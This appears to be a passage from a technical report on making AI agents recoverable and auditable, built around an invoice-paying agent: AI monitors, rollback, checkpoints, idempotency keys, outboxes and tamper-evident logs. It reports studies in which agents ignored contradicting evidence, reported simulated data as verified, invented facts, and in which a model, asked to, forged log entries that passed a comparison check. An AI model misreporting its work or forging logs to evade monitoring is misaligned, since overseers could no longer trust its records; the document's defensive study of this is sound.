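The advantage of counting sources depends on how easily the monitors are misled. With Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as monitors, every rule that required two of the three sources approved no fraud and blocked no correct payment in the held-out tests. A rule that required all three sources blocked 31% of correct payments, because one false record was enough to stop a payment. Zanolini tested only payments, and he concedes that this task might not need AI monitors if every source were a structured record. Three simple programs, each checking an independent record, would then tolerate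 one false record, in line with the 2f + 1 threshold. Models are useful here because they can find the amount in an email or on a web page.

The sources must also be independent. The invoice agent copies account numbers from suppliers' letters into the supplier file, so the letter and the file count as a single source. For a second source, the company needs something the letter did not influence, such as a phone call or the supplier's own portal.

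### When one control relies on another

Controls can also fail in combination when each of them works. Wang and colleagues state a condition for connecting them, which applies the logic of assume-guarantee contracts to a sequence of controls:

Γ ∧ Gᵢ ⊨ Aᵢ₊₁

Here Gᵢ is what one control guarantees, Aᵢ₊₁ is what the next control assumes, and Γ is the set of assumptions about the environment. The symbol ⊨ means that whenever the left side is true, the right side is also true.

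Suppose a clerk phones a supplier and confirms the account number in version 12 of the supplier's record. This check guarantees that the number in version 12 is right, but the payment step assumes that the current number is right. The check supports that assumption only if the record is still at version 12. If the agent writes version 13 between the call and the payment, the money can go to the wrong account even though the clerk and the payment step both worked correctly.

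This is the gap between check and action again. An approval tied to version 12 closes it only if the harness also locks the record from the moment it confirms the version until it has built the payment request. Without the lock, the agent could change the record in between. Once the request is built, the harness can sign it so that the bank rejects it if it is changed in transit.

The condition also helps designers find controls that don't fit together. For example, one control may guarantee that a payment is within its limit, while the next relies on the supplier being genuine. A designer who writes down both the guarantee and the assumption will notice that the first doesn't establish the second.

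### Evidence that agents did not use

Independent evidence helps only if someone acts on it. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs, in which teams of AI agents were mostly answering research questions and writing programs. For each run, the researchers also recorded whether anything contradicted the error before the run ended.

Such evidence was present in 68 of the 95 runs (72%), but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

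Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, and in 34 runs the agents responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response removed all of the wrong information, and only four removed any of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents soon got stuck again in a slightly different way.

Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have detected each error and reached the information that the error had corrupted. Several controls could apply to the same run, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The last column shows how each control would apply to the invoice agent.

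| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached | What it might mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| An independent reviewer that reads the unused evidence | 74% | A separate checker compares the supplier's letter with the file |
| A task contract fixed at the start | 67% | The agent pays only against an existing order, whatever its later plans |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 43% | The harness looks up the order again just before payment |
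| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% | The harness stops the agent after three identical attempts |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | The file accepts no account number without a record of who confirmed it |
| Human review | 33% | A clerk sees the letter and the proposed change side by side |

The independent reviewer could have helped in the most runs, but a recorded source was the most direct remedy more often than any other, in 20 of the 95 runs. In many of those runs, an agent invented a fact, which a rule against storing unsourced claims would have blocked. Returning the agent to an earlier checkpoint would have been enough in 35 runs.

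The percentages are rough. A language model, Claude, did the annotation, and no person checked how consistently it applied the categories. Humans had already labelled 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 59% of them, although the human labellers were answering a slightly different question. Nobody re-ran the tasks with the controls in place, so the table records judgements about what might have helped. The runs took place in test environments, and none of them changed a shared or outside system.

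The study includes only failed runs, so it leaves out every run in which agents caught an error and finished the task. Within each failed run, it follows the error that led to the failure, which by definition nobody had fully corrected. In several of these runs, agents did repair an earlier mistake before a different one caused the failure, so the finding that no response removed the wrong information doesn't mean that agents never recover.

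### How survival depends on recovery

The earlier model of clean, contaminated and failed runs can show how much recovery is worth. Let q be the chance per step that a clean run becomes contaminated, and b and r the chances that a contaminated run fails or recovers. A run leaves the contaminated state in one of those two ways, so

Pr(a contamination ends in failure) = b / (b + r)

With b = 0.05 and no recovery, every contamination eventually ends in failure. If r is also 0.05, half of them do, and if r is 0.25, one in six does. The results after 100 steps are:

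| Chance of contamination per step (q) | Chance of recovery per step (r) | Contaminations that end in failure | Runs that have not failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | All | 11% |
| 1.5% | 0 | All | 31% |
| 3% | 5% | Half | 31% |
| 3% | 25% | One in six | 64% |

A 5% chance of recovery at each step helps as much as halving the error rate. The model keeps its rates constant throughout a run, which is unlikely in practice because some errors are much harder to find than others.

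Recovery requires both detection and a repair that works. If the harness has a 50% chance of detecting contamination at each step, and half of its repairs succeed, r is 0.25. If it detects contamination just as often but never removes the wrong information, r is zero. For the invoice agent, blocking one suspicious payment is not a recovery if the wrong account number stays in the supplier file, because the next invoice from that supplier will use it.

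## Staging, rolling back and compensating for actions

Correcting the supplier file doesn't bring back money the bank has already sent. The company's options after an action depend on the kind of action.

| Kind of action | Example | What recovery requires | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible by restoring state | Changing an account number in the supplier file | The old number, saved before the change | Someone has edited or used the record since |
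| Deferrable | Sending a payment request | Somewhere to hold the request, and time before the payment is due | The next step needs the result immediately |
| Offset by compensation | Paying the wrong company | A refund from the recipient | The recipient refuses or has spent the money |
| Irreversible | Emailing a supplier's contract prices to its competitor | Nothing works afterwards, so a check has to come first | – |

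A payment moves down this table as time passes. The company can delete a payment request at no cost while it is still in the harness's queue, but not after the bank has paid.

### Transactions and sagas

Databases handle the first kind of action with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. For example, when the agent changes an account number, it should also record who confirmed the new one. If the harness crashes between the two changes, the database cancels the first, so the file never contains a number without a source. The database can do this because it logs its planned changes before making them and reads the log after a crash.

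A transaction requires the database to control everything being changed, so the company's database cannot cancel a transfer that a bank has already made. The database often also locks the records involved until the transaction ends. If the agent waited three hours for a reviewer in the middle of a transaction, nobody else could edit that supplier's record in the meantime.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for work that takes too long for one transaction. A saga is a series of short transactions T₁ to Tₙ, each with a compensating transaction C that offsets it. If the saga fails after step j, the system works backwards:

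T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose the company is buying a machine. The agent reserves $1,500 in the budget, pays that amount as a deposit, and tries to book a delivery, but no date is available. The saga requests a refund of the deposit and then releases the reserved budget.

Someone has to write the compensations in advance, and the system has to keep trying each one until it succeeds. Other people can see the intermediate states, so another department might cancel a purchase because the budget looks spent. The order of the steps also matters, so if the company can cancel a delivery booking for free, the agent should book the delivery first and pay last.

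### What a checkpoint leaves out

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state that the program can return to after a crash or a mistake. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 checkpoint systems for agents and found that they save different things. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the agent's messages and its progress through the task. Cline, a coding agent, saves the project's files and lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated virtual machines, saves a whole machine, including its memory, but none of these systems reverses the agent's effects on the outside world.

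Restoring only part of a system's state can produce a combination of old and new state that never existed before. Suppose a coding agent removes malware from a project, scans the result and notes that the scan passed. If someone then restores the files from before the clean-up but the agent keeps its note, the agent may release the infected project as verified. The invoice company would have the same problem if it restored Monday's supplier file while the agent kept Tuesday's note that a clerk had confirmed the account.

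Wu and colleagues measured how often restoring a checkpoint causes trouble. They ran 347 tasks on each of five frameworks, with DeepSeek-v4 as the model, and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run. In 67% of the 1,735 runs, the checkpoint omitted internal state that mattered to the rest of the task. In 28%, the restored parts came from different moments. Only 2.3% of runs lost track of a lasting outside effect, but most of the tasks involved local files and databases. An agent that mainly sends payments would face that problem far more often.

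Restoring old state also doesn't help if the agent then repeats the mistake. In 56 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

Undoing a change can require information that the change erases. If an agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, something must record the 30 first. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked a model to improve an agent's own software in 600 tasks and to write an undo procedure for each change. They tested the procedures from many different starting states. In 197 tasks the change worked but the undo failed, and asking the model to repair the procedure fixed none of them. Most of these changes needed undo commands that the model didn't have, such as one for restoring the order of a list of filters. With a larger set of commands, an automatic solver could undo 191 of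 the 197. An undo procedure therefore needs testing before anyone relies on it.

### GoEx and what followed

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for letting agents act first and having people check the result. It argued that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than the code that would produce it. For instance, it is easier to see that a folder contains the right files than to read a script that sorts them.

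The proposal depends on two safeguards. The first is undo, which the software around the agent may have to create, for example by copying an email before deleting it. Saving every version uses a lot of resources, so GoEx groups actions and saves the state at chosen points. The second is damage confinement, which limits the agent to risks the user accepts when actions have no undo. Nobody can reliably unsend an email, so a cautious user might let the agent read emails but not send them. Patil and colleagues suggest that a user might tolerate a pizza delivered to the wrong address but not want the agent dealing with their bank.

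By that standard, checking afterwards works poorly for paying invoices but well for updating the supplier file, provided that nobody uses the new number to make a payment before the check.

Later systems have added transactions, compensation and better checkpoints. Li describes AgentRewind, which restores an agent's files and memory together but treats calls to outside services as irreversible. When the agent repeats its steps after a restore, AgentRewind supplies the recorded results of those calls. Even so, recovery remains a minor topic in research on agents that keep state between tasks. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, classified 435 works and found that this research concentrates on storing and retrieving information. They call rollback the rarest capability.

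### Undoing a failed repair

STRATUS, which Yinfang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a team of AI agents that repairs cloud services. It follows a rule called transactional no-regression, under which a repair attempt must not leave the system worse off than before. If H measures how unhealthy the system is, for instance by counting errors and alerts, STRATUS keeps a repair only if

H(after) ≤ H(before)

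Suppose a service is failing 5% of its requests. An agent changes a memory limit, and failures rise to 20%. STRATUS restores the old limit, and the agent tries another fix with the failure rate back at 5%. The agent can therefore experiment without one bad guess making the next repair harder.

The rule works only if every change in the attempt can be reliably undone and nobody else is changing the system at the same time. H must also cover the harm that matters, since a repair that deleted customer records might reduce the number of errors. Undoing the attempt also doesn't recover the requests that failed during it.

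*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a design that checks repairs earlier, before anything runs. Agents can propose only seven types of repair action, and a small conventional program validates each proposal. If the program rejects a proposal, it reports which constraint the proposal broke, and the agent gets up to three attempts. This design limits which repairs an agent can try, so it would work well with the previous one, which limits what a bad repair can do. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the evidence for such methods comes mostly from test systems.

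### Undoing only what depends on the error

Returning to a checkpoint discards good work along with bad. If the agent updated 30 suppliers on Monday and got one wrong, restoring Sunday's file would lose 29 correct updates.

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by recording which steps depend on which. Each step is a point in a graph, with an arrow to every later step that used its result. When a step fails, the system follows the arrows and rolls back or replans only the steps they lead to. Suppose the wrong account number went into three payment requests and a cash forecast. The company would correct the number, rewrite the three requests and recalculate the forecast, leaving the other 29 suppliers alone. If the bank has already carried out one of those requests, the system can use the graph to identify the payment that needs a refund, but it can't undo the payment.

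This works only if the graph is complete. A language model reads many documents at once, and its software may not record which of them influenced a decision. Suppose the agent concluded from one supplier's letter that a whole group of companies had changed banks. If the graph had no arrow from that letter to the other companies' records, a rollback would leave those records wrong. When the dependencies are unclear, the harness can assume that each output depends on everything the model had read, which undoes more work than necessary but leaves fewer errors in place.

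### Cordon's outbox

Undoing an effect is unnecessary if it hasn't happened yet. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that holds an agent's external effects until the task is ready to be checked as a whole. It has three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works on a private copy of the files, so it can see its own changes but nobody else can. Messages, payments and other external effects go into an outbox, a list of actions waiting for release. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results it came from, the permission it needs and an idempotency key.
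2. **Validate.** The system checks the file changes and the outbox together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policies.
3. **Commit or abort.** If everything passes, Cordon makes the file changes permanent and releases the effects. If not, it discards both.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. For example, if an agent split an invoice to stay under the review limit, both halves would be in the outbox together.

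After a crash, Cordon keeps holding any effect that was still waiting. It resends an effect only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Without that evidence, it marks the sent effect for investigation or compensation.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as output filters and checks on individual tool calls, stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The result is less general than it looks because Cordon's developers built the workflows around the kinds of multi-step risk it was designed to catch.

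An outbox also can't hold an effect whose result the agent needs before it can continue. The agent can prepare a day's payments without knowing whether the first one succeeded, but it can't enter a booking number that the supplier hasn't issued yet. The network can also fail when the outbox finally sends an effect.

### One invoice, two payments

Suppose a clerk approves a $1,500 invoice, and the harness saves a checkpoint.

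1. The model writes a payment request and invents the reference 881-A. The bank pays $1,500.
2. The connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives, and the harness crashes.
3. The harness restarts from the checkpoint, in which the invoice is approved but unpaid.
4. The model writes a new request, with the reference 881-B.
5. The bank has never seen this reference, so it pays another $1,500.

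An agent that returns to a checkpoint after making a bank transfer can pay twice, even when no attacker is involved and the bank's duplicate check works as designed. Zheng and colleagues reproduced this fault with a simulated bank and an agent built from Claude Code and the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that returned to a checkpoint after the transfer, and in none of the ten runs without a restore. They also found reports of repeated or stale effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

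Wu and colleagues produced a double payment in LangGraph in a slightly different way. Their workflow submitted a payment and fetched the receipt in a single step, and LangGraph saves its state only when a step finishes. When the receipt service failed, the saved state had no record of the payment, so the workflow paid again under the same approval.

An idempotency key prevents this only if both requests carry the same key. The key changes if the model invents it, or if the harness calculates it from text that the model has since rewritten. A restore erases the key if the harness created it after the checkpoint and stored it only in the state that the restore replaces. If the key is based only on the supplier and amount, two genuine $1,500 invoices from the same supplier would share it, and the bank would pay only one. The company should base the key on the supplier and invoice number, and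 store it where a restore can't change it.

Saving the checkpoint at a different moment doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. When the action came first, recovery went wrong in 90 cases, typically by repeating the action. When the record came first, it went wrong in 93, typically by skipping an action that had never happened.

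The solution is a log of effects that survives the restore and distinguishes intended effects from committed ones. Before sending anything, the harness records that it intends to pay invoice 881. When the bank confirms, the harness marks the payment as committed. After a crash, the harness does not repeat committed payments, and it finds out what happened to any payment without a confirmation. It needs to record its intentions because a log of only confirmed payments would omit any payment whose confirmation was lost.

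ACRFence, a design that Zheng and colleagues have proposed but not built, would keep a log like this between the agent and its tools. After a restore, a small model would compare each new request with the log. If the purpose is the same and only details such as the reference have changed, ACRFence would return the recorded result to the agent without sending anything to the bank. If the payee or amount has changed, it would block the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. The model could make mistakes. For invoices, the harness can instead use ordinary software to compare the invoice number, payee and amount.

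The log should also record which approvals the agent has used, because a restore can bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one both times. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one.

### How often agents repeat an effect

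*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents recover when a service completes an action but its confirmation is lost. It runs each of 12 test workflows in pairs, once normally and once with the fault, to distinguish agents that can't recover from agents that can't do the task. The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in 2,880 pairs of runs against simulated services.

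The agents completed 84% of the normal runs. On tasks they had completed normally, they recovered from the fault only 47% of the time. When the harness simply retried after an error, 53% of trials produced a duplicate effect. Newer models still produced duplicates under the same retry rule, in 66% of trials for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% for GLM-5.2.

In the main study, attaching a key to every request reduced duplicates only from 53% to 45%, because just three of the 12 workflows used services that recognised keys. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise them in a further test with the two newer models, duplicates disappeared and the agents recovered in 97% of the cases they could normally handle.

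Keys are less useful when a fault interrupts an action halfway through. In four workflows where this could happen, neither simple retries nor keys ever led to a recovery. Checking the state before retrying worked in 26% of cases, all in one workflow. There, the agent could see that a new version of a service was already running and only had to redirect traffic to it. In another workflow, an abandoned lock file blocked every retry, and the harness had no procedure for removing it.

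Li's LIMBO benchmark tests stronger models and a wider range of faults. Across four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, letting the agent attach a key to every action that changes something cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The agents used the keys in 98% of episodes without further changes to the software. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delay caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates in those tests came from agents that sent the first request without a key, and in two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry.

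If the outcome of one payment in 1,000 is unclear, the invoice company would have 50 uncertain payments among the 50,000 it makes each year. At LIMBO's rates, those would lead to 14 duplicates worth a total of $21,000 without keys on every action, or two worth a total of $3,000 with them. The true figures depend on which faults occur in the company's bank connection, and most suppliers would probably return a duplicate payment.

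### Why asking the bank is not always enough

An agent that checks whether a payment went through before retrying can still cause a duplicate. The six strongest models in LIMBO nearly always checked, and they caused duplicates in 0.5% of episodes when the only problem was a lost confirmation, but in 56% when the original request was delayed. In those cases, they checked, found no payment, and sent another request before the first one arrived.

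Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a limit on the delay. Suppose a request times out. In one case it is lost, and in the other it will arrive after a delay δ. Until it arrives, every check gives the same answer in both cases. A policy that always completes the payment within time T when the request is lost has to send a second request by then. If a completed payment takes time λ to appear in the bank's records, and

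δ > T + λ

the policy also sends a second request when the first is only delayed, and the bank pays twice.

If the bank guarantees a maximum delay, the harness can wait that long and then check. In LIMBO, waiting two minutes almost eliminated duplicates when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 minutes. When the harness attached keys automatically, duplicates fell to 6% and the average episode took a minute and a half.

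A check that can miss a delayed payment may even increase duplicates. When agents had no way to look up an action, they usually asked a person, and 13% of those actions were duplicated. When they could look it up, they relied on the result, and the rate was about 30%. In another test, GPT-6 Sol received a message that the harness would verify any repeated request. The model then asked for human help less often, and its duplicates from delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%. The harness should therefore report to the model that an outcome is unknown, without indicating that it will resolve it.

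### A procedure for an uncertain payment

The invoice company's harness can combine these methods as follows:

1. **Record the intent.** Before contacting the bank, the harness saves the invoice number, payee, amount and approval in a log that no restore can change. It allows only one open entry per invoice.
2. **Attach a stable key.** The harness creates the key from the supplier and invoice number and saves it with the request. The model cannot change it.
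3. **Send the saved request.** If the bank confirms or rejects the payment, the harness records the answer and the procedure ends. If the answer is missing or unclear, the harness marks the outcome as unknown and blocks any other payment for that invoice.
4. **Query the bank.** The harness looks up the payment by its key. It does not ask the model whether the payment went through.
5. **Retry if it is safe.** If the bank has no record of the payment and recognises keys, the harness sends the identical request with the same key. If the bank doesn't recognise keys, the harness waits for the longest delay the bank guarantees and checks again before retrying. If there is no guarantee, a person decides.
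6. **Compensate if necessary.** If the bank has paid twice or paid the wrong company, the harness requests a refund. This is a new action with its own log entry and key, since a lost confirmation could otherwise lead to two refunds.

The company should find out how long the bank keeps keys. If the bank deletes them after a day, a retry on the third day looks like a new payment. The company should also rehearse the procedure by cutting the test connection at each step, because a harness that handles a crash before sending the payment may still fail if the crash comes afterward.

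### What no rollback reaches

Some effects remain no matter what the company restores. If the agent emails a supplier's prices to a competitor, deleting the message from the company's server doesn't make the competitor forget them. If it leaks a password, the company can cancel the password but can't take back what someone copied while the password still worked. If an agent controlling a machine injures a worker, legal compensation may pay for treatment but doesn't undo the injury.

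Other people also act on what an agent has done. A supplier that receives a payment notice may ship the goods, turn away another customer or pay its own staff. Withdrawing the payment a day later leaves the supplier with those costs.

For effects like these, the company has to rely on limited permissions and on checks before the agent acts. The harness can keep a list of the agent's tools and the kind of action each one performs, and treat any action by an unlisted tool as irreversible. It should classify each action by the effect that is hardest to undo. A refund can offset a $1,500 payment, but if the payment reference contains an employee's medical details, the recipient still has them after returning the money.

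## Logs that can serve as evidence

The harness keeps its log of effects so that it doesn't pay an invoice twice. The company may also need the log to prove a payment to outsiders, such as an insurer, a court or a supplier who denies receiving $1,500. They did not see the payment and have no reason to trust the company's software. The log is useful as evidence only if it contains the right facts and outsiders can check them without taking the company's word.

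### What an entry should contain

A log entry that reads "payment sent, success" leaves out the payee, the amount and the approval. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds a similar gap in a draft internet standard for agent identity, whose minimum log fields include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a logging system whose entries have eight fields. For one payment, the fields might hold:

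| Field | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay supplier 12 $1,500 for invoice 881 |
| Policy check | Version 7 of the payment rules allowed the payment |
| Human approval | A clerk's signed approval of this payee and amount, or a note that the rules required none |
| Execution | The exact request that the harness sent to the bank |
| Effect | The bank's confirmation and reference number |
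| Information used | The versions of the invoice, the order and the supplier record that the model read |
| Software | The versions of the harness and its tools |
| Delegation | The person or agent that asked for the payment, and the limits they set |

The log needs separate fields for the proposed, approved and executed actions because they can differ. If the model proposed $1,500 and the harness sent $5,100, an investigator should look for the fault in the harness. The design leaves out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models and some providers' contracts may forbid storing it.

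Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In an incident they invented, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check on a destructive command. A text search returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. They also wrote the searches, so a real investigation would probably go less smoothly.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns any data into a short value called a hash, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one digit of the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the previous hash:

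hᵢ = H(entryᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If someone changes entry 500 in a log of 50,000, its hash no longer matches the one stored with entry 501.

A plain hash chain can't reveal a change to its last entry, because no later entry contains that entry's hash. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, the chain exposed nine of the edits and missed the one in the last entry.

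A more serious weakness is that someone who controls the whole log can change entry 500 and recompute every later hash. At the 48 microseconds per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, this would take less than three seconds, and the new chain would pass every check.

A hash chain is also a clumsy way to prove a single payment. Suppose an auditor holds the final hash for the year, and a supplier disputes payment 500. The company has to hand over all 49,500 later entries so that the auditor can recompute the chain, although most of them concern other suppliers.

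### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this proof much shorter by combining the hashes in pairs. With four payments whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the tree is:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

To prove that the third payment is in the log, the company gives the auditor the payment's entry and the hashes h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get the root. If the result matches the root the auditor already holds, the log contained exactly that entry. Engineers call this an inclusion proof. The auditor learns nothing about the other three payments except these two hashes.

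A log of four payments needs a proof of two hashes, and a log of eight needs three, because each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree. For n entries, the proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. A year of 50,000 payments falls between 2¹⁵ (32,768) and 2¹⁶ (65,536), so a proof needs at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. *Right to History* measured a proof of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries, which fits this formula.

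Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 that tree-based logs stay practical at a large scale. According to *Right to History*, a proof from their log of 80 million events took 3 kilobytes.

### Why an outsider must hold a checkpoint

A Merkle tree doesn't stop the company from rewriting its log either, because the company can build a new tree with a new root. The auditor needs a checkpoint, which is a copy of the root and the number of entries at a certain time, stored where the company can't change it.

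Logs keep growing, so the auditor also needs to know that today's log still contains everything from the last checkpoint. A consistency proof establishes this. Suppose the auditor saved the root R₄ when the log had four payments, and it now has eight:

R₈ = H(R₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

The company sends only h₅₆₇₈, the combined hash of the four new payments, and the auditor combines it with the saved R₄. If the result is R₈, the first four payments are unchanged. Logs of other sizes may need a few more hashes, but the proof is still about as short as an inclusion proof.

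Checkpoints also expose a company that keeps two logs and shows one to the auditor and the other to the bank. Each log can be internally consistent, so checking only one doesn't reveal the deception. In ten such cases, Bindschaedler and colleagues detected none by examining a single log and all ten by comparing it with a published root.

A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. If an attacker takes over the harness at 11:00 and the last checkpoint was at 10:00, the attacker can rewrite the entries from that hour and add false ones from then on.

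The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed in the early 2010s. When someone visits a website, the browser relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created false ones for Google's sites. With Certificate Transparency, issuers submit certificates to public logs built on Merkle trees, and a site's owner can search those logs for certificates they never requested. Outside parties can compare checkpoints to check whether a log's operator is showing different versions to different people.

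Major browsers also reject a new certificate unless it carries signed promises from log operators to include it in their logs. An attacker can still obtain a false certificate, but it is nearly useless if the attacker keeps it out of the logs. The invoice company could copy this arrangement if its bank agreed to refuse any payment without a receipt from an outside log, but an outage at the log would then stop all payments.

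### Intact but incomplete

Hash chains, Merkle trees and signatures protect a log's integrity, so nobody can change its entries unnoticed. They don't ensure that the log is complete, with an entry for every relevant event. If the harness makes a payment and never logs it, all the hashes are still correct.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, produced incomplete logs even though no one had tampered with it. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one in a reply, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of 28 logs were missing tool calls that the model had made.

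Dai and colleagues then tested whether a hash chain would reveal deliberately false log entries. They added one to the log of another coding harness, aider, and modified aider to write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs because aider had computed it from the false log. A log kept outside the harness revealed the falsification in all 28 runs.

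None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself.

### A second writer

The outside log in these experiments covers two points that a harness can't avoid. A relay program between the harness and the model records every request and reply. Another program, on the machine where the agent works, records every process that starts and every file that changes. The harness cannot write to this log, and in the strictest tests it could reach the network only through the relay.

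Software then compares the two logs. An entry found only in the outside log was omitted from the harness's log, and one found only in the harness's log was invented or altered.

In one test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before making any of the records. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted changes and reported no invented entries in 84 unaltered logs. It reported omissions in 15 of those 84, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped.

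Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for having a record to compare it against. On another set of logs, with no such record available, one of the AI readers flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones.

The method has gaps that an attacker who knows its rules can exploit. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. It succeeded by repeating genuine sentences from elsewhere in the log, because the rules checked only whether a sentence had ever occurred. A one-line change let each genuine sentence account for only one entry, and this stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. However, in one log format, the stricter rule wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered logs.

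They also built a harness that changed a failed software test to a passed one, both in its log and in what it sent to the model. The relay recorded the false result as part of the conversation. The record of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed, because it included the test program's exit code.

These were all programming tasks that lasted at most seven minutes. The operator could also rewrite the outside log, unless someone else holds a copy. Here the model's provider did, and its copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs matched the outside log exactly.

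For the invoice company, the bank is the obvious second writer. The company already plans to compare the bank's list of payments with the harness's list every hour, and it should check for payments missing from either one. A payment that appears only on the bank's list may mean the harness failed to log it or a thief has the key. One that appears only on the harness's list may be delayed, rejected or invented. The bank's list doesn't show what the model read or whether a clerk approved the payment, so the company needs other records for those, preferably ones the harness can't write.

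Even a log kept by a second party can miss events that party can't see. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) propose that an independent service sign researchers' results and count every run, including failed ones, so that nobody can report only the best. They concede that a researcher can still do extra runs on a computer the service doesn't observe.

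### Claims that an auditor can settle

Companies often make statements such as "a person approves every payment" without specifying what would prove them wrong. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable only if four things are fixed before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
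- the rule for reaching a verdict

The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". An "undecidable" verdict must state which record is missing, so that the operator knows what to log in future.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to people outside it. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of that statement covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Before the agent sent each email, a signed-in person must have approved a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and contain the hash of the attachment.

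Three logs bear on the claim. The agent writes one, the authorization server writes another, and the mail gateway, through which every external email must pass, writes the third. The verdict depends on what the auditor finds:

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable for March | Settings show what the agent could send, not what it sent |
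| For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and a person approved the grant first | That email complied | The auditor still has to match every other email sent in March |
| The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, the gateway delivered the email, and the server's complete log has no grant | Contradicted for March | A confirmation in the agent's own window is not a grant |
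| The agent's entry names no grant, and the server has lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for that email | The grant may have existed |
| The agent's signed log is valid and has three emails, but the gateway's log has four | Undecidable for the fourth email | A person may have sent it from the same account |

One unapproved email contradicts the claim that every email was approved, but approved emails support it only if the auditor can rule out any others. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible months. In the first, the agent sends three approved emails. In the second, it also sends a fourth without approval and doesn't log it. The agent's log is the same in both months, so an auditor who reads only that log has to give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second month and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the verdict has to be "undecidable".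 Signing the log or giving an outsider a checkpoint of it doesn't help, because the signature and checkpoint would also be the same in both months.

The proof assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. The falsified logs in Dai and colleagues' experiment contained both omissions and invented actions, so an auditor should also check that logged actions happened. Zhao has not tested the method on real audits.

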